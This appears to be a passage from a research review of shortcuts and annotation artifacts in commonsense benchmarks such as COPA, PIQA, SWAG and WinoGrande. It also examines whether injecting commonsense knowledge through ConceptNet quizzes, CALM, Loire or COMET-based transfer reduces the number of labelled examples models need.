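$$\alpha_k = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[k \text{ is in exactly one option of } i], \qquad \pi_k = \frac{1}{\alpha_k}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[k \text{ is only in the right option of } i], \qquad \xi_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{n}$$

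Applicability, $\alpha_k$, is the number of questions in which the word appears in only one option. Productivity, $\pi_k$, is the share of those questions in which the option with the word is correct, so 50% means that the word doesn't help predict the answer. Coverage, $\xi_k$, is applicability divided by the total number of questions.

The word with the highest coverage is "a". It appears in exactly one option in 106 of the 500 questions (21.2% coverage), and that option is correct in 61 of the 106 (57.5% productivity). A solver that picked the option with "a" in those questions and guessed on the other 394 would get 61 + 197 = 258 right on average, or 51.6%. This small advantage may be due to chance, since 106 fair coin tosses give a split at least this uneven about 15% of the time.

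Choosing the option without "the" works slightly better than choosing the one with "a", because the option with "the" is right only 38.8% of the time. If the gains from the five words with the highest coverage added up, a solver would score about 57% on these 500 questions. But when Kavumba and colleagues trained RoBERTa on the options alone, it scored 59.6% on new questions, so it must have used something besides these five words. It may have used rarer words, or how likely each event is regardless of the premise.

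### Answering without the question

Other datasets contain far stronger shortcuts. In *Learning to Learn to be Right for the Right Reasons*, Kavumba, Heinzerling and colleagues (2021) examined Commonsense Explanation, in which the solver picks the reason why a statement such as "He drinks apple" makes no sense. In *Shortcutted Commonsense*, Branco, Branco and colleagues (2021) tested PIQA, CommonsenseQA, a dataset on arguments and another on school science. Zellers and colleagues tested SWAG before they built its replacement, HellaSwag.

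The table compares models trained and tested on the answer options alone with models given the full question. The last column gives the share of above-chance accuracy that remains without the question.

| Dataset | Model | Chance (%) | Options alone (%) | Full question (%) | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | RoBERTa-large | 20 | 21.8 | 73.8 | 3% |
| COPA | RoBERTa | 50 | 59.6 | 87.7 | 25% |
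| PIQA | RoBERTa-large | 50 | 73.5 | 79.5 | 80% |
| SWAG | BERT-large | 25 | 74.8 | 86.7 | 81% |
| Commonsense Explanation | RoBERTa-base | 33.3 | 82.1 | 87.7 | 90% |

In Commonsense Explanation, the word "not" is the best single clue to the right option. People who explain why a statement is false tend to deny something. For example, the right option for "He drinks apple" is "Apple can not be drunk". A model can use this pattern even if it has learned nothing about apples.

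The evidence for shortcuts in PIQA is less clear. Branco and colleagues argue that, without the goal, both solutions should be equally likely unless one is plainly nonsensical, which they say is not the case. But some of PIQA's published examples do have a nonsensical solution. In the question about the outdoor pillow, someone can use physical common sense to choose the trash bag over the tin can without knowing the goal. Branco and colleagues searched PIQA for predictive words and found none strong enough to explain the score. This result is as consistent with models using common sense to reject nonsensical solutions as with the subtler cues that Branco and colleagues suggest.

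Their other experiments don't settle the question. When they replaced words in the test questions with near-synonyms, searching for replacements that would change the model's answer, RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 79.5% to 30.6% on PIQA but only from 73.8% to 53.6% on CommonsenseQA. However, most PIQA solutions differ by just a word or two, so a small edit can easily change the model's answer. The model trained on PIQA also scored 55.2% on CommonsenseQA, where chance is 20%, without any training on that task, which would be very unlikely if it had learned only quirks of PIQA.

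### Balanced COPA

Kavumba, Inoue and colleagues built Balanced COPA so that models couldn't use word counts to pick the right answer. Five fluent English speakers wrote a second premise for each of the 500 questions, so that the wrong option became the right one. For instance, the options about the sock and the hammer also appear after "The man hid his feet", where the hole in the sock is the right cause. Each option is right once and wrong once, so every word has a productivity of exactly 50%. The new questions are only slightly harder for people, who scored 97% on a sample of the balanced set and 100% on a sample of the original.

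The researchers also divided COPA's 500 test questions in two. The easy part contains the 190 questions that RoBERTa answered correctly from the options alone in all three training runs, and the hard part contains the other 310. They then gave BERT-large and RoBERTa-large new output layers and fine-tuned them on different training sets.

| Model | Training questions | Easy (%) | Hard (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
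| BERT-large | 500 original | 83.9 | 71.9 | 12.0 |
| BERT-large | 500 balanced | 76.8 | 72.8 | 4.0 |
| BERT-large | 1,000 balanced | 74.7 | 74.4 | 0.3 |
| RoBERTa-large | 500 original | 91.6 | 85.3 | 6.3 |
| RoBERTa-large | 500 balanced | 87.4 | 85.4 | 2.0 |
| RoBERTa-large | 1,000 balanced | 88.9 | 89.0 | −0.1 |

Kavumba and colleagues conclude that BERT relies on cues and RoBERTa doesn't appear to, although RoBERTa's gap of 6.3 points between easy and hard questions is statistically significant. A gap alone is weak evidence of reliance on cues, because the easy questions may be easier for other reasons. Three older systems, which judged causes by how often words occur together in large collections of text and were never trained on COPA's labels, had gaps of 0.6, 4.7 and 6.3 points. RoBERTa's gap is within that range, and BERT's is well above it.

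The balanced training sets are a better test because they remove only the cues in the training data and leave the test questions unchanged. With 500 training questions, balancing cut BERT's gap by 8.0 points and RoBERTa's by 4.3, so both models had probably used cues, RoBERTa less than BERT. Balancing raised accuracy on the hard part by just 0.9 points for BERT and 0.1 for RoBERTa, and the larger gains there came only with twice as many labels.

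A small number of balanced questions may be enough to reduce a model's reliance on shortcuts. Kavumba, Heinzerling and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on 450 original questions in short bursts, and after each burst they adjusted it based on its errors on questions drawn from a set of 100 balanced ones. The model scored 92.6% on the easy questions and 89.7% on the hard ones, higher on both than a model they trained on 1,000 balanced questions.

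Balancing the words leaves other cues in place. In *Doing Good or Doing Right?* (Han and Wang, 2021), a model that only measures how similar two texts are in meaning scored 66.8% on COPA by choosing the option closer to the premise, compared with 69.5% for fine-tuned BERT. Han and Wang then wrote new test questions in which one option is a cause of the premise and the other an effect. For "The accident was my fault", the options are "I was absent-minded" and "I felt guilty". Each pair appears twice, once with a question about the cause and once with a question about the effect, so a model that ignores this difference scores 50%.

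BERT scored 51.5% on this test. RoBERTa scored 73.0%, compared with 86.3% on ordinary COPA, and only 69.2% after training on Balanced COPA. BERT, ALBERT and a newer model called DeBERTa also did worse after balanced training, possibly because they saw each pair of options twice and learned more about topics than about causes. Han and Wang reduced the problem by adding a penalty to the training loss:

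$$L = (1-\lambda)L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\,(z_0^r - z_1^r)^2$$

$L_{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary loss, and $z_0^r$ and $z_1^r$ are the model's scores for the two options when cause and effect are reversed in the question. Neither option is a good answer to the reversed question, so the penalty pushes their scores together. With $\lambda = 0.01$, RoBERTa reached 83.9% on the new test and 87.7% on COPA.

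### Do models trained on 8 to 100 examples use the cues?

All of these models trained on hundreds of labels, whereas Kavumba, Takahashi and Oda (2022), in *Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?*, used prompt-based fine-tuning to train RoBERTa-large on between 8 and 100 COPA examples. They ran each experiment three times. For cues in the options alone, they kept the earlier division into 190 easy and 310 hard questions. To find context cues, which link an option to the premise, they shuffled the words within each option and trained RoBERTa on the result. It still scored 78%, and they classed the questions that most models trained this way solved as having context cues.

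| Examples | With context cues (%) | Without context cues (%) | With option cues (%) | Without option cues (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 83.0 | 55.7 | 79.1 | 77.4 |
| 16 | 81.6 | 57.9 | 77.0 | 77.4 |
| 32 | 82.4 | 53.5 | 77.7 | 76.8 |
| 64 | 84.4 | 53.8 | 80.2 | 78.1 |
| 96 | 87.0 | 57.9 | 83.7 | 80.4 |
| 100 | 87.9 | 54.2 | 84.6 | 80.0 |

The first two columns of scores don't support Kavumba, Takahashi and Oda's conclusion that few-shot models rely heavily on context cues, because the questions "without cues" are those that other copies of RoBERTa failed. Suppose that two copies of a model use no cues. Both answer the same 280 of the 500 test questions correctly and pick at random between the two options on the other 220, so each scores 78%. The first copy fails about 110 questions, all among those 220, and the second gets half of them right. Of the 390 questions that the first copy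 got right, the second gets 335 right, or 86%. Sorting the questions by the first copy's failures therefore gives the second copy scores of 86% and 50%, a wider gap than any in the table.

Shuffling the words doesn't rule out the use of common sense either. A reader who sees "foot hammer a dropped his he on" can still work out that this is how the man broke his toe. Many COPA questions depend on such associations between events, which the test is partly meant to measure.

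The "without cues" scores are also imprecise, because the overall accuracies imply that the group has only about 90 questions, which gives a margin of error of roughly 10 points. The gap is already 27.3 points after 8 examples, which are too few to teach a model much about COPA's quirks, so most of it probably comes from RoBERTa's pretraining. The gap therefore doesn't support Zhou and colleagues' claim that models overfit correlations in a task's data when labels are scarce.

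The same experiments gave a much clearer sign of a shortcut on natural language inference. After 16 MNLI examples per label, the model scored 98.7% on HANS pairs that fit the overlap rule and 7.4% on pairs that contradict it. Difficulty alone would push accuracy towards 50%, and only a misleading cue would push it far below that. No COPA score in the table is below 53%.

For cues in the options alone, the gap is at most 1.7 points with up to 32 examples and grows to 4.6 points at 100. RoBERTa's gap of 6.3 points with 500 labels continues the trend, although that model had a new output layer. This pattern is expected if models learn weak cues from labels. Among 8 examples, fewer than two on average have "a" in just one option, so a model has almost no chance to learn such cues from COPA with very few labels. Among 100 examples there are about 21, split roughly 12 to 9. The evidence that models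 use these cues more as labels are added is modest, because the growth is small and the two groups of questions differ.

### What adversarial filtering removes

Dataset builders have tried to remove cues before anyone trains on the data. Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018) introduced adversarial filtering in *SWAG*. They had a language model write far more wrong endings than they needed, trained classifiers to tell real endings from generated ones, and replaced the generated endings that the classifiers identified. They repeated this with new random splits of the data until the classifiers' accuracy stopped falling.

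BERT nevertheless scored 86.7% on SWAG soon afterwards, close to the human score of 88%. It still scored 60.4% without the context and with the words of each ending shuffled, so much of its success came from the choice of words. When Zellers and colleagues ran the filter again with BERT as the classifier, its accuracy stopped falling at about 75% because the old generator's endings didn't pass for human writing. With OpenAI's GPT as the generator, accuracy fell below 30%. HellaSwag uses GPT as the generator and BERT as the classifier, and BERT-large scored 47.3% on it after full training.

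WinoGrande has no generated options to replace, so Sakaguchi and colleagues removed whole questions with an algorithm called AFLite:

1. Fine-tune RoBERTa on 6,000 questions, discard those questions, and use the model to turn each of the remaining 47,000 into a list of numbers.
2. Train 64 simple linear classifiers on these lists, each on a different random set of 10,000 questions, and have each classifier predict the answers to the rest.
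3. Score every question by the share of these predictions that are right.
4. Remove up to 500 of the highest-scoring questions, provided that their scores are at least 75%.
5. Repeat until fewer than 500 questions qualify or fewer than 10,000 remain.

Filtering WinoGrande with AFLite left 12,282 questions. RoBERTa scored 50.0%, the level of chance, on the filtered test set when it had only the words around the blank. The no-candidate baseline also showed fewer shortcuts in WinoGrande than in the original Winograd problems. AFLite also removes questions with patterns that word counts don't detect. In one removed question, a monkey loved the balls but ignored the blocks because he found "them" exciting. A solver can answer it by matching the positive word "exciting" to the thing the monkey loved.

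However, matching "exciting" to the loved object is also sensible reasoning about monkeys. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that this problem is unavoidable. Common sense consists largely of expectations that usually hold, such as that people are happy to receive gifts, and a dataset without such correlations can't teach them. Removing too few correlations also fails. In their example, the training phrases "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. No single word predicts the label, but a model can memorise the pairs and then misjudge "not very good". Balancing every combination of words would prevent this but leave the model nothing to learn.

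A filter also removes only the cues that its own model can detect. Bisk and colleagues applied AFLite to PIQA with BERT's representations, and RoBERTa still scored 73.5% without seeing the goals. Schwartz and Stanovsky describe the result of such filtering as an arms race, in which models solved several filtered datasets within a year or two. The best score on HellaSwag, for example, rose from 47% to 93%. High scores alone don't show that the newer models found subtler cues, because better common sense could also explain them.

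More direct evidence shows that HellaSwag's endings still contain clues to the correct answer, and that a few-shot model can use them. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) prompted large language models with ten HellaSwag examples that showed only the endings and the correct letter, then asked them to choose among new endings, also without the context. Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters chose correctly 58.5% of the time, where chance is 25%.

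Models may use style to pick the right HellaSwag ending without seeing the question, since people wrote the right endings and a machine wrote the wrong ones. Memorisation is a less likely explanation, because the models scored near chance when given the question with blank or identical options. The models may also have inferred the missing question from the options. When Balepur and colleagues asked four models to guess the question and then answer it, three did better on HellaSwag than with the endings alone. On a set of school science questions, they examined 43 cases in which Llama 2 had guessed an answerable question and picked the right option, and 42% of the guessed questions matched the original in meaning. A high score without the question can therefore come from reasoning as well as from a shortcut, and it doesn't show what a model does when it has the question.

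### Word cues in newer benchmarks

Simple word patterns still predict the answers in many benchmarks for large language models. Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024), in *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*, trained basic classifiers on 19 of them, using single words, word pairs and measures of readability. They scored the classifiers with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

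$P_o$ is the classifier's accuracy and $P_e$ is the accuracy expected from guessing. The best classifier scored above 0.2 on nine of the 19 benchmarks. On a balanced two-choice task, that means an accuracy above 60%. On the same measure, a classifier that sees only the answer options scores 0.19 on COPA and 0.47 on PIQA.

The strongest results, above 0.6, came from a test about corporate lobbying and one about spatial inference. The collection also included CommonsenseQA 2.0, a two-choice successor to CommonsenseQA. On that dataset, readability measures worked better than words for selecting a classifier. Word cues also predict most of the answers in JustLogic, a deduction dataset from 2025.

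Whether large models use these patterns is less certain. Pacchiardi and colleagues compared how well 44 models did on the questions the classifiers got right and on those they got wrong. Models from Meta, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Writer tended to do better on the questions the classifiers got right, but after correction for multiple tests the p-values were between 0.05 and 0.10. The researchers call the evidence inconclusive and note that those questions may just be easier, a problem that also affects the COPA results. Settling this would take experiments that change the cue without changing how hard the question is.

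## Does injecting commonsense knowledge reduce the need for labelled examples?

Researchers have tried to teach models commonsense knowledge using questions built from a knowledge graph, exercises on ordinary sentences, the layouts of photographs, and inferences generated by COMET. This can greatly reduce the number of labelled examples needed. In one study, small models given such training performed about as well with 100 labelled examples as models without it did with roughly 500 to 2,500. But the training also gives models practice in answering questions and makes later fine-tuning more reliable, and both would help even if the material contained no common sense.

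### Questions built from ConceptNet

In *Teaching Pretrained Models with Commonsense Reasoning*, Li, Chen and Yu (2019) made multiple-choice questions from ConceptNet. They took chains of two triples, hid the item in the middle and asked the model to pick it. One question asks what "is an antonym of alone and meanwhile is capable of sing in church" (answer: people).

For a chain $A \xrightarrow{R_1} B \xrightarrow{R_2} C$, let $\mathcal{R}_1$ be the set of items that $A$ is linked to by $R_1$, and $\mathcal{R}_2$ the set of items linked to $C by $R_2$. An item can belong to both sets, to either one alone, or to neither. A question can ask for any combination of these four groups except none or all of them, which gives $2^4 - 2 = 14$ kinds of question. About 3.1 million English triples yielded more than 167 million questions. Li and colleagues trained each model for only one pass through the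 data, because they found that longer training could damage its general language skills.

They then fine-tuned the models on CommonsenseQA. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs. XLNet is similar in size to BERT and learns to predict the words of a text in varying orders.

| Labelled examples | BERT | BERT after quiz | GPT | GPT after quiz | XLNet | XLNet after quiz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
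| 100 | 34.9 | 42.5 | 27.9 | 37.7 | 25.0 | 43.6 |
| 400 | 41.7 | 47.0 | 30.2 | 40.5 | 29.8 | 45.8 |
| 1,600 | 47.5 | 53.4 | 38.5 | 44.2 | 38.7 | 50.6 |
| 3,200 | 51.8 | 54.9 | 45.5 | 46.5 | 47.1 | 53.4 |
| 9,741 | 57.3 | 59.3 | 50.8 | 51.5 | 57.3 | 59.3 |

Without the quiz, BERT needs about 490 labels to score as well as it does with 100 labels after the quiz, estimated by linear interpolation. GPT needs about 1,450 and XLNet about 2,530. The saving is proportionally much smaller when the target is the score of a plain model trained on all 9,741 examples, which models trained with the quiz still need between 6,900 and 8,700 examples to match.

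The most impressive-looking gain, XLNet's 18.6 points with 100 labels, may have come mainly from the quiz teaching the model to answer multiple-choice questions at all, since plain XLNet was only five points above chance with the same number of labels. CommonsenseQA also favours the method because Talmor and colleagues built it from ConceptNet, and *Beyond Language* calls it unfair to use the graph on such a dataset. On CosmosQA, which comes from blogs, the quiz raised BERT's accuracy from 58.3% to 58.9%, less than the variation between runs. Li and colleagues report no few-shot results for that task.

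### Exercises on ordinary sentences

*Pre-training Text-to-Text Transformers for Concept-centric Common Sense* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2020) describes CALM, a concept-aware language model that uses no knowledge graph. CALM is T5-base trained on 500,000 Wikipedia sentences with three tasks. In the first, the model rebuilds a sentence from its nouns and verbs, given in random order. In the second, it repairs a sentence whose nouns or verbs have been swapped, such as "tree grows on the apple". In the third, it sees a real sentence and a distorted one and writes out the real one.

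After a first round on all three, the model supplies its own distorted sentences, namely its attempts at the rebuilding and repairing exercises. The total loss is then

$$L = L_{\text{rebuild}} + L_{\text{repair}} + \beta\left(L_{\text{choose}}^{\text{rebuild}} + L_{\text{choose}}^{\text{repair}}\right)$$

The terms in brackets measure how well the model distinguishes real sentences from those it generates, and $\beta$ sets their weight. With full training sets, CALM beat T5-base by 1.4 points on CommonsenseQA, 2.7 on OpenBookQA, 2.9 on PIQA and 2.1 on aNLI. Training T5-base for the same number of extra steps on its original pretraining task changed its scores by at most 0.1 points. A plot of accuracy by fraction of training data shows that CALM's gains are larger at smaller fractions, and Zhou, Lee and colleagues infer that CALM already holds some of the knowledge the tasks require.

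Two of their other results make this doubtful. They tested the model's knowledge directly by having it fill in missing words in ConceptNet facts, and its first answer was right 6.5% of the time, compared with 5.9% for T5-base. They also compared three ways of training the model to tell real sentences from distorted ones. Its PIQA score was 70.7% when it was trained to write out the real sentence, 68.8% when it named the correct option, and 67.8% when it judged one sentence at a time as true or false. These versions use the same source sentences, yet their scores differ by as much as CALM's whole gain on PIQA. The format of the exercise evidently matters a good deal, whatever facts the model learns from it.

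### Layouts of photographs

People seldom write down how big a fork is compared with a table, but photographs show it. In *Beyond Language*, Cui, Lan and colleagues trained a copy of BERT-base on COCO, a collection of about 120,000 photographs with captions and with labelled boxes around the objects. The model reads a caption such as "a woman eats in the restaurant" and predicts the boxes one by one. Its loss is

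$$L = \sum_t \left(\lVert \hat{b}_t - b_t^* \rVert_2 - \log p(l_t^*)\right)$$

Here $\hat{b}_t$ is the predicted position and size of box $t$, $b_t^*$ is the true one, and $p(l_t^*)$ is the probability the model gives the right label, such as "cup". The researchers then froze this copy of BERT and fed its output and that of an ordinary language model into the layer that scores the answers. They call the combination Loire.

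Loire is a useful test of the hypothesis because its results cover all five WinoGrande training sizes. The table gives the best development accuracy from five runs.

| Labelled examples | RoBERTa-large (%) | With Loire (%) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 52.4 | 52.6 | 0.2 |
| 640 | 62.0 | 63.1 | 1.1 |
| 2,558 | 68.7 | 70.4 | 1.7 |
| 10,234 | 75.1 | 76.6 | 1.4 |
| Full set (about 40,000) | 79.1 | 81.1 | 2.0 |

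The gain is smallest where labels are scarcest, the opposite of what Zhou and colleagues' hypothesis predicts. This doesn't refute the hypothesis, because RoBERTa with a new output layer has hardly begun to learn the task from 160 examples, and a model that can't yet do the task can't use extra knowledge. The larger gains are uncertain too. With the full training set, Loire scored 78.0% on the test questions, below both published results for plain RoBERTa-large (79.1% and 78.2%).

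With BERT-base on CommonsenseQA, Loire raised average accuracy from 59.0% to 60.1%. In the control experiments, attaching a second, unmodified BERT gave 59.1%, and attaching one trained on the captions' text gave 59.5%. About half of the gain may therefore come from the layouts rather than the text, but a difference of half a point is within the variation between runs.

### One sentence through commonsense knowledge transfer

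Zhou and colleagues designed their method to combine the strengths of graphs and plain text. Graphs contain explicit commonsense relations, but their triples are short and artificial. Ordinary sentences are varied but omit most causes and motives. COMET can connect the two because it generates inferences for sentences that aren't in any graph.

The process starts with a sentence from Wikipedia or a collection of books, for example "he wants to cook a meal". A program adds a randomly chosen relation, such as xNeed (what the person needs beforehand), and COMET completes the triple with "to buy ingredients". Zhou and colleagues did this for 10 million sentences, using relations for intentions, reasons, effects, needs, wants and reactions.

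T5 then trains on the results in two ways. One is an extension of its original gap-filling exercise. With $s$ for the sentence, $r$ for the relation, $o$ for the inference and a tilde for a part with gaps, a random choice among four masking schemes decides what the model must restore:

- Text masking hides parts of the sentence, so the model learns $P(s \mid \tilde{s}, r, o)$. It might have to restore "cook a meal" given that the person needs to buy ingredients.
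- Commonsense masking hides parts of the inference: $P(o \mid s, r, \tilde{o})$.
- Bidirectional masking hides parts of both: $P(s, o \mid \tilde{s}, r, \tilde{o})$.
- Relation masking hides the relation, so the model has to work out that buying ingredients is a need and not, say, an effect: $P(r \mid s, \tilde{r}, o)$.

The gaps fall more often on nouns and verbs than on other words.

The other exercise is a four-option question. Given that someone plans to cook a meal for himself, the model must choose what he needs for that. The right option is "to buy ingredients". "To eat food" is COMET's inference for the same sentence under a different relation, what the person wants. "To get prepared" and "to find a job" are needs, but for other sentences, one about an exam and one about saving for a car. A model that ignores either the sentence or the relation will choose one of the wrong options.

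### Results and controls

Zhou and colleagues gave T5-base, which has 220 million weights, different kinds of additional training, then fine-tuned each resulting model on the full training sets of six tasks. The table gives development accuracy in per cent, averaged over three seeds.

| Additional training | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA | PIQA | aNLI | Social IQa | COPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
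| None | 61.88 | 58.20 | 68.14 | 61.10 | 65.1 | 71.4 |
| More text infilling | 62.05 | 58.43 | 68.32 | 61.42 | 65.3 | 71.8 |
| Text infilling on graph triples | 60.22 | 56.17 | 66.51 | 59.92 | 62.7 | 68.5 |
| Rule-built questions from the graph | 63.10 | 57.97 | 68.27 | 60.15 | 65.7 | 72.4 |
| Distillation from COMET | 61.83 | 56.54 | 67.35 | 60.94 | 64.8 | 71.0 |
| CALM | 63.32 | 60.90 | 71.01 | 63.20 | 66.0 | 72.2 |
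| Knowledge transfer from GPT-2 | 60.39 | 56.95 | 68.48 | 60.14 | 66.2 | 72.8 |
| Knowledge transfer from COMET | 64.11 | 61.58 | 72.26 | 64.37 | 67.3 | 73.4 |

Transfer from COMET gives the best score on every task, between 2.0 and 4.1 points above plain T5. Additional text infilling, the gap-filling exercise from T5's pretraining, gains at most 0.4 points, so longer training alone doesn't explain COMET's advantage. Infilling on bare triples from ATOMIC's 2020 edition, the graph COMET learned from, makes T5 worse on all six tasks. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the triples are too short to prepare a model for longer questions. Distillation, which means training T5 to reproduce COMET's inferences, doesn't help either. The rule-based questions, built with Li and colleagues' method, help on some tasks and hurt on others.

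The GPT-2 control uses the same exercises but replaces COMET's inferences with text from GPT-2 large, an ordinary language model. Zhou and colleagues describe the results as very poor and conclude that their method transfers knowledge rather than just adding more text. That holds for four of the tasks, but on Social IQa and COPA the GPT-2 version beats plain T5 by 1.1 and 1.4 points. Those gains are half of COMET's on Social IQa and 70% of COMET's on COPA. COPA's development set is so small that COMET's whole gain there amounts to two questions.

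The control isn't a clean test even where it fails, because poor inferences could teach a model false associations that cancel out the benefit of practising the format. COMET also makes mistakes. Bosselut, Rashkin and colleagues (2019) report in *COMET* that human judges accepted at most 77.5% of the inferences the original version generated for ATOMIC events. Those events were much simpler than sentences from Wikipedia.

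Zhou and colleagues write that CALM and the other text-only methods were trained on the same data as their own method, but CALM's scores on the four tasks also used in the 2020 study are identical to those published there, including the standard deviations. The scores probably come from the older model, which was trained on 500,000 sentences rather than 10 million. Knowledge transfer still scores higher when it uses only a million sentences, though by less than a point on PIQA and CommonsenseQA.

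Zhou's team also fine-tuned COMET on the tasks, and it reached only 45.3% on CommonsenseQA and 60.7% on PIQA. They take this as a sign that the transfer step is necessary. But Branco and colleagues fine-tuned a COMET model that also started from BART and learned from the same edition of ATOMIC, and that model scored 71.8% and 78.3%. They added a new layer for ranking the options and chose the learning rate separately for each task. The low scores therefore seem to reflect how Zhou's team fine-tuned COMET, which makes them weak evidence about its commonsense knowledge.

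### What the ablations add

Removing the gap-filling exercise from the method lowers accuracy by 2.0 points on CommonsenseQA and 2.7 on PIQA, and removing the four-option question lowers it by 1.5 and 0.8. Removing a single masking scheme usually lowers accuracy by less than a point. Replacing the carefully chosen wrong options with random ones lowers it by about half a point on CommonsenseQA. These small differences are hard to interpret because the full method scores up to 1.2 points higher in the ablation results than in the main results.

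The order of training matters more. Training on gap-filling and then on questions works as well as training on both together, but the reverse order scores 1.7 points lower on PIQA and 1.1 lower on CommonsenseQA. Zhou and colleagues point out that gap-filling resembles pretraining while the questions resemble the final tasks, so a gradual change of format seems to help.

With a tenth of the sentences, the method keeps 86% of its gain on CommonsenseQA and 73% on PIQA. If the benefit came from collecting separate facts, a tenfold cut should shrink the gain more, unless the most useful facts are so common that a million sentences already cover them.

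It is also odd that PIQA shows the largest gain, because it asks about tools and materials, while the injected relations concern people's needs, motives and reactions. RoBERTa-large scored higher on PIQA when given only the candidate solutions than T5-base does when given the goals as well. A model that merely became better at rejecting nonsensical text could therefore gain several points on PIQA.

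### Are the gains larger with few labels?

Zhou and colleagues report that their method's advantage over the baselines grows as they reduce the training data. Their only evidence for this is a plot for models with 220 million parameters, with no table of scores. The horizontal axis shows fractions of each dataset, so the same fraction can mean very different numbers of examples from one dataset to another. They also used only three seeds, which is few for the smallest training sets, where results vary most.

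The experiments probably used other labels as well. The team chose learning rates and batch sizes using a separate set of labelled questions. And if they started from the standard T5, the model had already been trained on COPA, one of the SuperGLUE tasks.

The claim is still plausible, because Li and colleagues found the same trend with exact counts and five runs per size. But the trend supports the hypothesis less than it seems to, because these methods supply practice with questions as well as knowledge. Knowledge alone wouldn't help a model that struggles with an unfamiliar question format, but practice could. Practice should also help most when labels are few, since a few thousand labelled examples would teach the format anyway.

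### Knowledge, format or steadier training?

In *Rethinking Why Intermediate-Task Fine-Tuning Works*, Chang and Lu (2021) first trained RoBERTa-large on two intermediate tasks without commonsense content. For one, they cut Wikipedia sentences in half, had GPT-2 write three false endings for each, and trained RoBERTa to pick the true one. For the other, they removed the contexts from HellaSwag, so the model only had to pick the ending that wasn't machine-written. They then fine-tuned the model on target tasks that included Social IQa and three sizes of WinoGrande, using 36 combinations of settings and seeds for each pair of intermediate and target tasks.

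Both exercises helped about as much as the complete HellaSwag. The effect was clearest with 160 WinoGrande examples. Without extra training, RoBERTa's loss on those examples hardly changed, so the model was not learning, but it did learn after any of the three exercises. With more labels, the exercises improved the best runs less and less, but they still raised the average because fewer runs failed. As few as 2,000 practice questions noticeably improved results on WinoGrande with 2,558 labels.

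Some exercises hurt performance. Training RoBERTa to judge whether sentences are grammatical lowered its best WinoGrande score by 3.8 points, and training it to spot endings with shuffled words lowered it by 3.5. Chang and Lu suggest that useful exercises teach the model to summarise a whole text's meaning at the position that feeds the new output layer. They concede that their own exercises may involve some reasoning, and telling a real ending from one generated by GPT-2 could sometimes take common sense.

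More stable training may explain one of the largest gains attributed to injected knowledge. Branco and colleagues compared BART with COMET, a model built from BART, on a two-choice test about arguments. Over five seeds, BART averaged 65.5% with a standard deviation of 15.4 points, and COMET averaged 79.0% with a standard deviation of 0.5, so some of BART's runs had probably failed outright. On CommonsenseQA, where BART trained reliably, COMET scored 2.0 points lower than BART.

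Evidence from other language tasks also suggests that the content of injected facts can matter little. In *Revisiting the Knowledge Injection Frameworks*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave random facts to several models that normally receive facts about the people, places or things in a text. The results hardly changed across 12 datasets. In entity classification, for example, ERNIE reached an F1 score of 75.3 with matching facts, 75.4 with random ones and 75.1 with random noise, compared with 73.6 for BERT. These models receive the facts during fine-tuning, and Fu and colleagues note that injection during pretraining has had some success, so the finding may not apply to COMET's inferences.

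There is also some evidence that the knowledge itself matters. In *On Commonsense Cues in BERT for Solving Commonsense Tasks*, Cui, Cheng and colleagues (2021) found with two measures that BERT uses relevant commonsense knowledge when it answers commonsense questions. Li and colleagues varied the content of their quiz while keeping its format. Questions about a single relation, or about an item that satisfies both relations, raised BERT's CommonsenseQA score from 57.3% to 59.1%. With more complicated questions, such as which item satisfies neither relation, the score was 56.4%, so practice with the format was evidently not enough by itself.

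That comparison is flawed because the right answer to a "neither" question is an unrelated word. Training on such questions rewards a model for avoiding associations, which prepares it badly for CommonsenseQA and could hide a benefit from the format. The comparison also used the full training set, where practice should matter least.

The controls suggest that content adds a point or two when labels are plentiful, while practice and steadier training probably account for much of the larger gain when labels are scarce. Zhou and colleagues did not test this directly. A direct test would pair each sentence with an inference COMET wrote for a different sentence, which keeps the style and format but removes the knowledge, and compare the models at 100 labels.

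### Does injection prevent shortcuts?

This research aims partly to keep models from relying on shortcuts. In *Self-Supervised Knowledge Triplet Learning for Zero-Shot Question Answering*, Banerjee and Baral (2020) propose training on knowledge graphs partly because human labels can carry biases that a model learns instead of the task. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a model with injected knowledge may be less likely to fit spurious correlations, but they didn't test this. They report only ordinary accuracy, which can rise whether or not a model uses shortcuts.

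The nearest test is by Branco and colleagues, who ran the same trials on their COMET model and RoBERTa-large. COMET scored 72.4% on PIQA without the goals, almost the same as RoBERTa's 73.5%. In the near-synonym test, COMET's accuracy fell from 79.4% to 28.6% on PIQA and from 72.7% to 50.1% on CommonsenseQA, slightly larger drops than RoBERTa's. Training on a commonsense graph clearly didn't make COMET robust, but it may still have helped, since there were no trials of plain BART for comparison. All the models were trained on full datasets, so the results don't show directly whether training on the graph reduces the need for labelled examples.

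In a better experiment, researchers could add a harmless word to the right option in 90% of a small training set, then test each question twice, once without the word and once with it in a wrong option. The drop in accuracy between the two versions would measure reliance on this shortcut, and using the same questions in both would control for their difficulty. Running this with 16 to 512 labels on plain T5, T5 after knowledge transfer and T5 after training on mismatched inferences would show whether the knowledge itself reduces that reliance. Researchers should compare models with similar accuracy on the questions without the word, since a generally better model is likely to do better on both versions.

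### Larger models

Over the range these studies cover, the gains don't shrink with model size alone. Knowledge transfer raised the average score on the six tasks by 2.9 points for T5-base and 3.1 for T5-large, which has 774 million weights. But models with better pretraining seem to benefit less. BART, which starts from higher scores than T5-large on all six tasks, gained 1.8 points on average. Loire raised scores on the CommonsenseQA test set by 1.9 points for BERT-base, 0.8 for RoBERTa-base and 0.4 for RoBERTa-large. Lourie and colleagues found no benefit from adding knowledge graphs to T5's training.

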